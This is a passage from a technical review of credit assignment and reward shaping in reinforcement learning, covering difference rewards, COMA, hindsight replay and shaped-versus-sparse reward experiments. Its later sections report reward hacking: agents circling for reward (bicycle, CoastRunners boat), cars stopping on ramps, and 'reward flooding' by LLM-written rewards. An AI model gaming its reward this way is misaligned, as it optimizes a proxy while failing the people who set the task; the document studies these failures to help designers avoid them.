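A difference reward requires a *default action* to replace the agent's own. Doing nothing, the obvious choice, may be a poor baseline. In the example with N cars, suppose each car's action has a mean of 10 instead of 0. A default of 0 then leaves a large offset in the first car's reward, while a default of 10 removes it.

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer proposed rewarding each agent with the team reward minus its expected value over that agent's possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed. They named this the "aristocrat utility" and showed that, under mild approximations, it gives the least noise among difference rewards. But the expectation depends on how likely the agent is to choose each action, and changing the agent's reward changes those probabilities. In practice they often replaced the agent's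 action with a fixed default close to the average action, which almost always worked better than removing the agent. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, from the same line of work, adds that a higher signal-to-noise ratio helps only if the signal doesn't shrink.

The default matters in traffic too, because removing a car changes how everyone else drives. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains simulated drivers to challenge a motion planner. To measure their contribution, it replays the scene with these drivers behaving like background traffic instead of removing them. The proof that this comparison leaves the average gradient unchanged requires the replay to be independent of the trajectories the drivers actually took.

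### Learning the counterfactual

Computing a difference reward usually requires running a simulator again for every agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced these runs with a critic. Their method, COMA, learns Q(s, **a**), the expected return when the team takes the joint action **a** in state s. The advantage of agent i is

Aᵢ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(s, **a** with aᵢ replaced by b)

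where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions b. This has the form of the aristocrat utility, applied to the return instead of a single reward. Changing probabilities cause no inconsistency here, because at every update the subtracted term contributes zero to the average gradient. The network takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions, so it doesn't need a separate output for every combination of the team's actions.

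In tests on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with 35 training runs per method, COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of the final test games in four scenarios. A version with the same kind of critic but an ordinary state-value baseline won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. COMA was ahead each time, but the two methods' 95% intervals overlapped in every scenario except the third.

The method depends on accurate values for actions that the agent rarely takes. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), Castellini, Devlin and colleagues argued that a reward function is easier to learn than Q, because the reward for each observed state and action doesn't change as the policy improves. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, computes a difference reward at every step and uses the sum of these rewards in REINFORCE. A second version, Dr.ReinforceR, learns the reward function with a neural network.

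The experiments compared the methods on two tasks in a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs each. With the true reward function, Dr.Reinforce learned good policies for every team size. With a learned reward function, it did equally well when three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, but it fell behind in larger teams, where the reward network's errors on randomly chosen states and actions were also larger. In the other task, where a team pursues moving prey, these errors stayed small and the learned version performed close to the exact one. COMA did worse than the learned version in both tasks, and with five or eight pursuers it also did worse than agents trained separately with REINFORCE on the shared reward.

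Some errors in the reward model do more harm than others. When Castellini and colleagues added symmetric random noise to the reward for each alternative action, the errors tended to cancel in the average. Setting some rewards to zero distorted the result much more, especially in the landmark task, where every state has a meaningful reward.

The proof that the method leaves the average gradient unchanged has a gap. The subtracted sum includes terms from later steps. Those terms depend on later states, which the agent's present action influences, so only the term from the same step is a valid baseline. Suppose one car changes lanes, which lets another reach its exit five seconds later and earns the team a reward. When the reward arrives, replacing the first car's action at that moment changes nothing, so its difference reward is zero. The car gets no credit for making room, although the true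 gradient would make that action more likely. An exact version of COMA would give it credit, because Q includes the later reward.

### Exact replays and learned critics

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, compared exact counterfactuals with learned ones, using the same learning algorithm for both. In the simulation, eight agents, including ground crews and aircraft, fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with different actions. Each agent's difference reward is the burning that its water or firebreak prevented during one step.

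The main comparison used MAPPO with eight training runs per reward. The score measures how long cells burned, so lower is better.

| Reward or credit | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Count of cells treated at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Exact one-step difference reward | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The exact difference reward outperformed each of the others in all eight pairs of runs with matching seeds. It also outperformed the reward for treating cells near the fire, so its advantage didn't come only from giving each agent individual feedback. It still performed best when Moghaddasi changed the rules about water and firebreaks.

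The replay has to use the same random events as the original, because subtracting a counterfactual with independent random events adds noise instead of removing it. With independent random draws for the fire's spread, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times larger, and almost half the values were negative, although treating a cell can't increase burning in this simulator.

The COMA-style critics predicted the team's return well, explaining more than 90% of its variance, but estimated individual contributions badly. The credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replaying each action to the end of the trial. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The cause resembles the problem with action values at small time steps, where a small error in a large value can exceed the difference between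 two actions.

The excessive size of the credit can't by itself explain the poor result, because MAPPO rescales its advantages. The order of the actions matters more, but there was too much noise to check it even with 256 replays per action. Half of the policies trained with the critic had also stopped changing because their outputs lay beyond a fixed limit. Removing the limit let most of them continue learning but didn't improve the score, so this doesn't explain the poor result either.

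Researchers are still changing what the learned counterfactual conditions on. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a predictor that averages over the teammates' behaviour, while COMA's critic takes their actual actions as input. The predictor has less to learn, but it can't account for what the teammates did at that moment.

Teams of language models offer another way to obtain a counterfactual, because one model can answer again without the other's help. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a "Thinker" writes down its reasoning and a "Solver" gives the final answer to a mathematics problem. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward when the Solver works alone. Subtracting the solo reward leaves the average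 gradient unchanged if the solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, but it reduces the variance only if the solo reward is a better baseline than zero.

With GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem, the counterfactual method raised four models' accuracy on a 500-problem test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward. These gains are about as large as the standard error of a single score. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45% on a set of competition problems. The counterfactual method also used extra computation for the solo answers. GRPO already subtracts the average reward for each problem, so the solo reward had less noise left to remove than it would have had without a baseline.

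## Experiments comparing sparse and shaped rewards

A shaped reward can speed up learning by reducing the variance of the gradient estimate, by leading the controller to useful states it would otherwise rarely visit, or by giving a critic something to learn from before the first success. A faster learning curve is consistent with all three. To isolate the effect of variance, an experimenter would have to measure the variance at the same policy under both rewards. Training both learners on the same recorded trials would rule out better exploration, and removing the critic would rule out a better critic. Published comparisons rarely include any of these checks, so the best clues usually come from the choice of task and algorithm.

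### Ruling out parts of the task

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analysed the effect on exploration. They started from UCBVI, an algorithm for tasks with a finite number of states that adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. In the worst case, such an algorithm has to visit every state at least once. Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, also receives a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the best policy's value function V*(s). It scales the bonus by this estimate and caps every learned value at βṼ(s), where β is at least 1 and large enough that

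V*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s) for every state s

The cap lets the learner rule out actions. Suppose the best policy's value at a junction in a maze is 0.9, and Ṽ is 0.5 at the entrance to the left-hand corridor. With β = 1.5, going left can't be worth more than 0.75, so the learner soon stops going left and leaves the rest of that corridor unexplored. With β = 2, the cap is 1, so the learner has to explore the corridor.

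They proved that the main term in the learner's total shortfall depends on the number of states that the cap can't exclude, rather than the total number of states. The proof assumes that β is valid, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that each state can occur at only one step of a trial, and that the learner knows the reward function from the start.

In simulated mazes, shaping helped more when the learner could rule out more of the maze. The benefit was large in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and the goal was on the left, and much smaller in one where the agent started at one end. Values of β up to 1.5 made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning. The value estimates were made by randomly rescaling the true optimal values, so they were probably better than most designers could supply. The mazes had no random events and the algorithm has no policy gradient,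 so lower gradient variance can't explain the gain, and the simulations don't show how shaping helps an algorithm such as PPO.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a property that predicts whether algorithms with random exploration can solve a task. They defined it through a simple algorithm called GORP. At each step of a trial, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, follows each with random actions until the trial ends, and repeats this m times. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average return and moves on to the next step. With A actions and T steps per trial, this takes

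T² Aᵏ m = T² Aᴴ steps, where H = k + log m / log A

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

H is about as long as the whole trial, T, if only one sequence of actions earns a reward, but it grows only with the logarithm of T if each correct action before the first mistake earns a point. H stays just as short when the controller gets all its points at the end, so rewarding partial success matters more than rewarding it immediately.

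The SNR of a policy gradient follows the same pattern. In the earlier task with ten choices, each right with probability ½, rewarding only complete success requires 1,023 trials to reach an SNR of 1. Giving a point for each right choice before the first mistake reduces this to about 15 trials if the points arrive at the end, and to about five if they arrive immediately and the learner uses the reward-to-go. The best policy is the same in all three cases.

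Laidlaw and colleagues tested their measure, the effective horizon, on 155 games and grid worlds. PPO found an optimal policy for 95 of them within five million steps. In 80 of those 95, choosing the action with the highest value under a random policy was optimal, compared with 24 of the other 60. Estimates based on the effective horizon also ranked the tasks well by difficulty, and their correlation with the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81.

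Their results on shaping were weaker. They created 77 shaped versions of 33 grid worlds and compared the predicted change in training time with the actual one. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for deep Q-learning (DQN), while a competing measure reached 0.70 for DQN. Shaping typically changed training time by a factor of only about 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, because measures that ignore the reward, and so predict no change, were typically off by those factors.

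The predicted changes are also puzzling, because the shaping was potential-based. If the potential is zero at the end of every trial, GORP makes the same choices with and without shaping, so the true effective horizon can't change. The predicted changes must come from potentials that weren't zero at the end of a trial, or from imprecision in the bounds used to estimate H.

The theory assumes deterministic tasks with a finite set of actions and leaves out generalization from one state to similar ones. Deterministic tasks have no environment noise, so these experiments can't show whether shaping reduces the effect of that noise. They also can't show whether shaping helps by improving exploration or by making the critic's task easier.

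### A constant penalty against a distance reward

Vasan and colleagues compared three rewards for a simulated arm that moves its fingertip to a target. The guiding reward at each step is 1 if the fingertip is inside the target and minus its distance to the target otherwise. The contact reward is 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. Trials with either of these rewards always last 1,000 steps. The third reward is −1 per step until the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops, which ends the trial.

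They trained SAC 30 times with each reward, using the same settings. It learned fastest with the guiding reward, and most slowly and erratically with the constant penalty. But the final policies trained with the constant penalty reached the target about three times as fast on an easy version of the task and twice as fast on a hard one, and they stayed inside it longer. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they did about as well on the easy version as the policies trained with that reward, and better on the hard one.

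Sparse rewards alone don't explain the difference in quality, because the contact reward is also sparse and its policies, when scored by contact, were only as good as those from the guiding reward or slightly better. The constant penalty also came with a different rule for ending a trial, which required the arm to slow down on the target. This may have taught the arm to stay there, which policies trained with the other rewards often failed to do.

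SAC may have learned faster with the guiding reward because the reward improved exploration, made the critic's task easier, or both. Lower variance in a score-based gradient estimate can't be the reason, because SAC updates its policy through the slope of a learned critic and doesn't multiply returns by scores.

Vasan and colleagues also used the constant penalty on two real robot arms and two small wheeled robots, which learned from camera images without any previous training. Each task had five runs of 60,000 to 160,000 steps, with at most about 4.4 hours of robot experience per run. The learning curves rose on all four robots. On the two arms, the final policies were slightly faster than policies trained with a guiding reward and stayed on the target longer.

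### How often the untrained policy succeeds

Before training a robot, Vasan and colleagues counted how often it reached the goal in 20,000 steps of random actions. In simulation, they had varied the time limit after which an attempt restarts, and the limits that produced more of these accidental successes also led to better learning. They chose ten successes as a rule of thumb for the real robots.

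Such a count should matter because it is related to the SNR. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and each trial succeeds with probability p, the SNR per trial is p/(1 − p). When p is small, the SNR of a batch is therefore about equal to the expected number of successes in it. Ten expected successes give an SNR of about 10, which is enough for a single update to achieve about 90% of what the exact gradient would.

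SAC uses a different gradient, but its critic also needs successes to learn from. The critic trains on random batches of 256 past steps. If ten of every 20,000 steps reach the goal, about one batch in eight contains such a step.

The relevant count is successes per hour of experience, not per attempt. One arm reached its target about 13 times in 20,000 steps with attempts of three or six seconds, but only eight times with 30-second attempts. A longer attempt gives the arm more time to succeed, but the arm can also get stuck far from the target, and it gets fewer fresh starts.

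All four robot tasks met the threshold and the robots learned all four, which supports the rule but doesn't show that a robot with fewer accidental successes would have failed. The simulations, with 30 runs per setting on four tasks, are better evidence that learning fails below the threshold.

### Turning failures into successes

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, had earlier found a way to make successes common without shaping. Their method applies to tasks with many possible goals, where the policy receives the current goal as an input. After a failed trial, the learner stores the experience a second time with a different goal, such as the place where the object ended up, so that the trial counts as a success. This requires an algorithm, such as DQN or DDPG, that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose, so it doesn't work directly with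 REINFORCE.

In a small test, the agent starts with a random string of bits, flips one bit per step, and gets −1 per step until the string matches a target. DQN alone solved this for strings of up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, it solved strings of up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible states.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box, using DDPG with five random seeds. With a sparse reward, DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for rarely visited states led to some progress only on sliding. DDPG with hindsight replay solved all three almost perfectly.

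"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested several shaped rewards in place of the sparse one. Each was a function of the object's distance from its goal, and some rewarded the reduction in distance at each step. DDPG didn't solve any task with any of them, with or without hindsight replay. The paper gives two likely reasons. The shaped rewards differ from the measure of success, which is whether the object is close enough to the goal at the end. They also penalize pushing the box the wrong way, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

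If clumsy pushes usually lower the reward, the average gradient favours leaving the box alone, so a less noisy estimate would only make the agent learn this avoidance faster. The invariance theorem doesn't apply to these rewards, because they replaced the sparse reward instead of adding a potential-based term to it.

Later work tried to correct or extend hindsight replay. *ARCHER* (2018) increases the rewards in replayed trials to counter a bias in hindsight replay. It improved on ordinary hindsight replay even with a shaped reward, but its final performance with that reward was still lower than with sparse rewards. *Competitive Experience Replay* (Liu, Trott and colleagues, 2019) adds a contest between two agents to encourage exploration.

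Hindsight replay also has limits. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), it never learned to stack even two blocks, while a method that added demonstrations succeeded in 99% of attempts with two or three. With four blocks, this method succeeded in 1% of attempts when rewarded only for the complete stack, but 91% when rewarded for each block in place. The same change raised the success rate of a second version from 54% to 73%. These figures are medians across runs of each run's best result. Like the points for right choices in the ten-choice task, the reward for each block gives credit for partial success without penalizing clumsy movements. It could have helped both exploration and the critic, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

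### Larger batches in driving

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about noise because it varied the batch size as well as the reward. It trained PPO in the driving simulator CARLA. One reward, from an earlier system called Roach, adds up terms for the car's speed, position and orientation, using hand-written driving rules. *CaRL*'s own simpler reward is based on the share of the route completed in each step, with deductions for offences such as speeding, and a collision ends the trial. This reward gives far fewer hints about how to drive, though it isn't sparse.

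The table shows the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Each figure is an average over five training runs, followed by the standard deviation across runs.

| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, with many terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Using four times as many samples per update roughly quadruples the SNR. The simpler reward then went from clearly worse to slightly better than the best result with the Roach reward. We would expect this if noise had limited performance with the simpler reward and the Roach reward's extra terms had partly compensated for it.

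With the Roach reward, the larger batches made learning much worse. On many routes the car stayed still, which earned good scores for position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that less noisy updates made it harder to escape this poor solution.

The experiment doesn't prove either explanation, because nobody measured the variance of the gradient. For the same amount of driving, larger batches also mean fewer updates. At the end of training with the Roach reward, the car had started to accelerate but hadn't yet learned to steer, so more updates might have helped. Jaeger and colleagues later trained with the simpler reward on 300 million samples instead of 10 million and increased the batch size to 16,384. The score of a slightly modified system rose from 31 to 64, though this change again combined more data with larger batches.

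### Drones and obstacles

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) compared a reward for progress with one for passing gates. The progress reward is the reduction in the drone's distance to the next gate, so it is a differential reward. They trained single drones with PPO or a close variant and tested each policy on 50 simulated three-lap flights. The table gives the share of flights completed and the average lap time.

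| Track | Progress reward | Gate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100%, 4.76 s | 100%, 5.29 s |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | 98%, 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98%, 5.68 s | 94%, 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

The progress reward produced faster drones on open tracks but failed completely with obstacles, which forced the drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it. Without discounting, the negative reward from a detour cancels out once the drone returns. But an untrained drone rarely gets past the obstacle, so it usually receives only the negative reward. The failure is therefore probably an exploration problem that discounting makes worse. Fifty flights measure how reliable a trained policy is, but not how often training would produce a good one.

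On the harder tracks, training against an opponent helped more than training with a denser reward. When two drones trained against each other with sparse rewards for passing gates and finishing laps first, the resulting policy won 91% of its simulated races on average. Against a drone trained alone with a reward for progress, it won all 50 races on the open figure-eight track and 42 of 50 on the open complex track. Adding a dense reward for overtaking to the progress reward didn't have this effect. An opponent that improves during training makes winning gradually harder, which may provide some of the guidance a designer would otherwise build into the reward.

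### Recent work on manipulation

Some policy-gradient methods learn nothing without a dense reward. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) trained robot hands with two such methods that also use recorded data. Both failed with a sparse reward, but succeeded in 19% and 38% of attempts with a hand-designed dense one. The paper suggests that the policy gradient caused the failures, but the comparison can't show whether successes were too rare to produce any gradient or the gradient was just noisy.

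In other tasks, a dense reward only speeds up learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a controller to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version got −1 per step and 100 for reaching the target, while the other was also rewarded for turning in the right direction. In five runs each, the version with the sparser reward learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end.

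*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that many recent robot-learning systems use only sparse rewards for success. This is easier when training starts from a policy already trained on demonstrations. On ten long manipulation tasks in Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *AtomicRL* (2026), one such policy succeeded in 89% of attempts before any reinforcement learning. At that rate, the formula for a 0-or-1 reward gives an SNR of about 8 per trial, so noise is no longer the main obstacle to using a sparse reward.

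Shaping can still help such a policy. *DenseReward* (2026) used PPO to improve a robot policy pretrained on demonstrations, adding a learned estimate of progress to the sparse reward for success. It scaled the progress reward so that the total over a trial was comparable to the reward for success. The results matched or exceeded those with the sparse reward alone. PPO uses a critic, so the improvement could come from better value estimates as well as a less noisy gradient.

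In *AtomicRL*, a network trained on demonstrations estimates the robot's progress on each part of a task, and the learner can receive an extra reward for that progress. Zhang and colleagues argue that even with dense rewards, a robot that completes three parts of a task and fails at the fourth will have lower estimated advantages for its earlier, correct actions. Their method weakens the influence of a failed part on the parts before it. This limits how much later noise multiplies each score, but it can introduce bias. For example, if the robot puts a cup down out of its reach and fails later as a result, that action is penalized too little.

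With two pretrained policies, the complete method succeeded in 99.0% and 98.8% of attempts, compared with 95.4% and 94.8% for ordinary PPO. The complete method also made the robot practice and explore more on the parts it had not mastered, so these figures don't isolate the effect of changing how credit was assigned.

### Rewards written by models

Designers increasingly use other models to shape rewards. Vasan and colleagues describe Eureka, a 2023 method by Ma and colleagues in which a language model writes reward functions and an evolutionary search selects among them. Other methods use vision-language models to assess a robot's progress. Vasan and colleagues warn that these methods need a lot of computation and that the models can hallucinate or give feedback too imprecise for tasks where exact positions matter. A search over many rewards can also find one that suits a particular training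 algorithm, so success with that reward doesn't show that shaping generally helps with the task.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare pairs of images and turns its preferences into a potential instead of a reward. If the potential is zero at the end of each trial, the model's mistakes can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. The experiments are designed to compare this method with a sparse reward, a hand-designed dense reward, and a reward learned from the same kind of preferences but used directly. The last comparison is the most useful because it can separate the effect of the preferences' quality from the effect of how the learner uses them.

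### Changing the reward during training

A designer can also start with a dense reward and gradually remove it. HuRL did something similar by fading out its heuristic.

*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) proposes the opposite order. The agent first explores with a sparse reward and later gets an additional potential-based reward for being close to the goal. Free exploration at the start is meant to teach the agent more about its surroundings. With a 0-or-1 reward and a policy gradient, though, a first phase without any success wouldn't change the policy, so this order needs either some early successes or an algorithm that can store experience from that phase and use it later.

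### Conditions for shaping to help

The experimental results are most consistent for tasks where the untrained policy almost never succeeds. In these tasks, a learner needs some source of partial success, which can come from shaping, replayed goals, demonstrations or a suitable opponent. Where accidental successes are common enough, a sparse reward often only slows learning, and the final policy can be as good as one trained with a shaped reward, or better.

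Shaping also has to reward steps towards the goal that an agent can take early in training. A reward for each completed stage, such as a block in place or a gate passed, worked in tasks where a reward based on distance would penalize clumsy attempts or necessary detours. Distance-based rewards worked well when the direct route was open, as it was for the simulated arm and the drones on tracks without obstacles.

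More data per update reduces the need for hints if noise is the main problem, as it seems to have been with the simpler driving reward. More data doesn't help if the shaped reward itself favours standing still or leaving the box alone.

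## When shaping changes the behaviour that is learned

A shaping term can raise the SNR and still make the controller worse, because the average gradient estimate points towards a higher shaped return, even where that means doing the task worse. The earlier controller chooses a single number a from a Gaussian with variance 1 and receives a reward of 0.01a plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. It needs 102 trials for an SNR of 1, and the average gradient points towards larger values of a. Suppose a designer wrongly believes that smaller values are better and adds a bonus of −0.1a. The total reward is then −0.09a plus noise, the SNR rises from 0.0098 to 0.31, and about three trials are enough for an SNR of 1. The learner now lowers a quickly and reliably, which reduces the task reward, and a larger batch makes it do so more reliably.

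### A test for loops

Many harmful bonuses share a simple flaw, which is that the agent can collect them again and again without finishing the task. To check for it, take any closed loop of L steps that returns to its starting state, and let C be the discounted sum of the bonuses on the way round. Repeating the loop for ever earns

C + γᴸC + γ²ᴸC + … = C / (1 − γᴸ)

If C is positive, looping can beat finishing.

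Suppose an agent on a line gets 10 for reaching a goal, which ends the trial. To speed up learning, the designer adds 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. One step forward and one step back earns C = 1 over L = 2 steps, so with γ = 0.99, repeating this forever earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50. An agent one step from the goal therefore gets 11 by finishing, but 49.75 by turning back and then alternating forever.

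Training on this reward can look successful for a while. From ten steps away, the best policy takes nine steps towards the goal and then goes back and forth, earning a total of about 54. Going straight to the goal earns about 19.

In this example, finishing is the better choice if the bonus is below about 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.999 the limit is only 0.02, so a designer who raises γ to suit a smaller time step also has to reduce the bonus per step.

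Potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged, fixes the problem in the example. Here the potential Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal. The table shows the total discounted reward for an agent one step from the goal.

| Behaviour | No bonus | +1 per step forward | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Turn back and alternate for ever | 0 | 49.75 | 1 |

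The potential-based bonuses add 1 to both rows, so finishing stays ahead by 10. C is still slightly positive for this loop, at 0.02, so with a discount a positive C is only a warning. The designer has to compare the total for looping with the total for finishing, including the task's own rewards.

Klassen gives an undiscounted example with a chain of four states, a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step forward makes every back-and-forth loop worth +1, so an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop. Giving the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 keeps this bonus but subtracts 3 for each step back, which returns the loop's total reward to its original −2.

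The acceleration bonus in Han and colleagues' hybrid reward fails this test because a slow car can collect it by alternately accelerating and braking. But a reward can pass the test and still lead to the wrong behaviour. For example, the robot arm learned to avoid penalties by not touching the box, which involved no loop.

### The bicycle and the boat

The best-known example of such a loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, gaining reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and losing none on the rest. The agent used Sarsa, an algorithm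 that learns action values, so a noisy policy gradient did not cause the failure.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

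OpenAI used the game's score as the reward and added no shaping term. DeepMind (2020) nevertheless treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. That is a fair reading, since the targets lead players along the course. It also shows that the task's reward can be hard to distinguish from shaping.

### Rewards in published driving research

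Driving rewards usually combine many terms, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 clearly used shaping. The shaping terms encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, avoid changing lanes or steer straight. Good driving sometimes requires departing from each of these behaviours.

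Eight of the ten papers they examined closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the task's reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policies.

Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher return.

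Another test is to find how often a car can crash before a reward favours staying parked. If a reward gives 1 per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a crash, a car that crashes once every 100 kilometres scores the same as a parked one. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would accept 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

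These calculations about rewards don't show that the trained cars crashed more often. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the learned driving. They suggest that trial and error had removed any such loopholes, since all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. One team did report a milder effect. Its reward encouraged the car to keep to the centre of the track, and the car did that instead of taking the best line.

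### Rewards tuned by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning designed rewards for a small grid world. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

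Shaping was unnecessary, because every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward anyway. The final rewards of 53% of participants failed to encode the task for at least one placement of the food and water. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward directly, so noisy learning can't explain these failures.

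One participant chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy for this reward is to drink forever, even though its ranking of the four conditions looks sensible. An agent that keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step, whereas one that leaves to eat risks becoming thirsty on the way and receiving −1 per step. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions in this way, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time.

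People who designed rewards by trial and error also fitted them to particular algorithms. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least for the easiest placements, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learning did the task with each. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate almost completely reshuffled the ranking, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. With one reward, the agent spent about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training at a discount factor of γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

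They also compared 107 of the participants' rewards across algorithms. The plain task reward was the best for PPO and A2C. All of this comes from one small task where the plain reward was learnable, so it is limited evidence about tasks where the plain reward isn't. It shows that faster learning with one algorithm is only weak evidence that a shaped reward is good.

### Better learners and flawed rewards

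*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of when a learner could exploit a reward. Two rewards are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. On the line, switching from finishing to stepping back and forth raises the shaped return from 11 to 49.75 and lowers the task's return from 10 to 0. The definition is strict because one such pair of policies makes the rewards hackable, even if no learner would ever find it.

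In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied which learners find such policies. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them and scored the agents with the true reward. As they enlarged the agents' networks, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Agents with small networks merged and slightly slowed the cars behind. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast but left the controlled car stuck.

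Other ways of strengthening the agent had similar effects. In an Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, letting the agent set its acceleration more precisely, without changing how often it made decisions, left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one. The true and flawed rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so a flawed reward can be unsafe to optimize even if it correlates with the true reward across ordinary behaviour.

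Pan and colleagues designed these rewards to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary designs fail. They also did not vary gradient noise. But if a less noisy gradient lets a learner optimize its reward more thoroughly, reducing the noise should expose the same flaws. The driving experiments by Jaeger and colleagues are consistent with this, since larger batches left the car standing still when it was rewarded for good position and orientation.

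### Recent measurements

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested shaping rewards written by language models, mostly Claude Haiku 4.5, in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They trained PPO on grid worlds with ten runs per condition. On LavaGap, where the agent must cross a room without stepping in lava, it succeeded in 64% of trials with the sparse reward and 38% with a reward the model wrote in one attempt. On the small version of DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and open a door, success fell from 99.8% to 85%. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", in which the agent can accumulate shaping rewards without completing the task.

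Shaping did harm where PPO could already learn, but it helped enormously on a larger DoorKey grid, where PPO succeeded in only 2.3% of trials with the sparse reward. A reward that the model had revised after short test runs raised this to 97.6%. The revisions themselves deserve less credit than these figures suggest. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the same advice about common faults before its first attempt, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revising.

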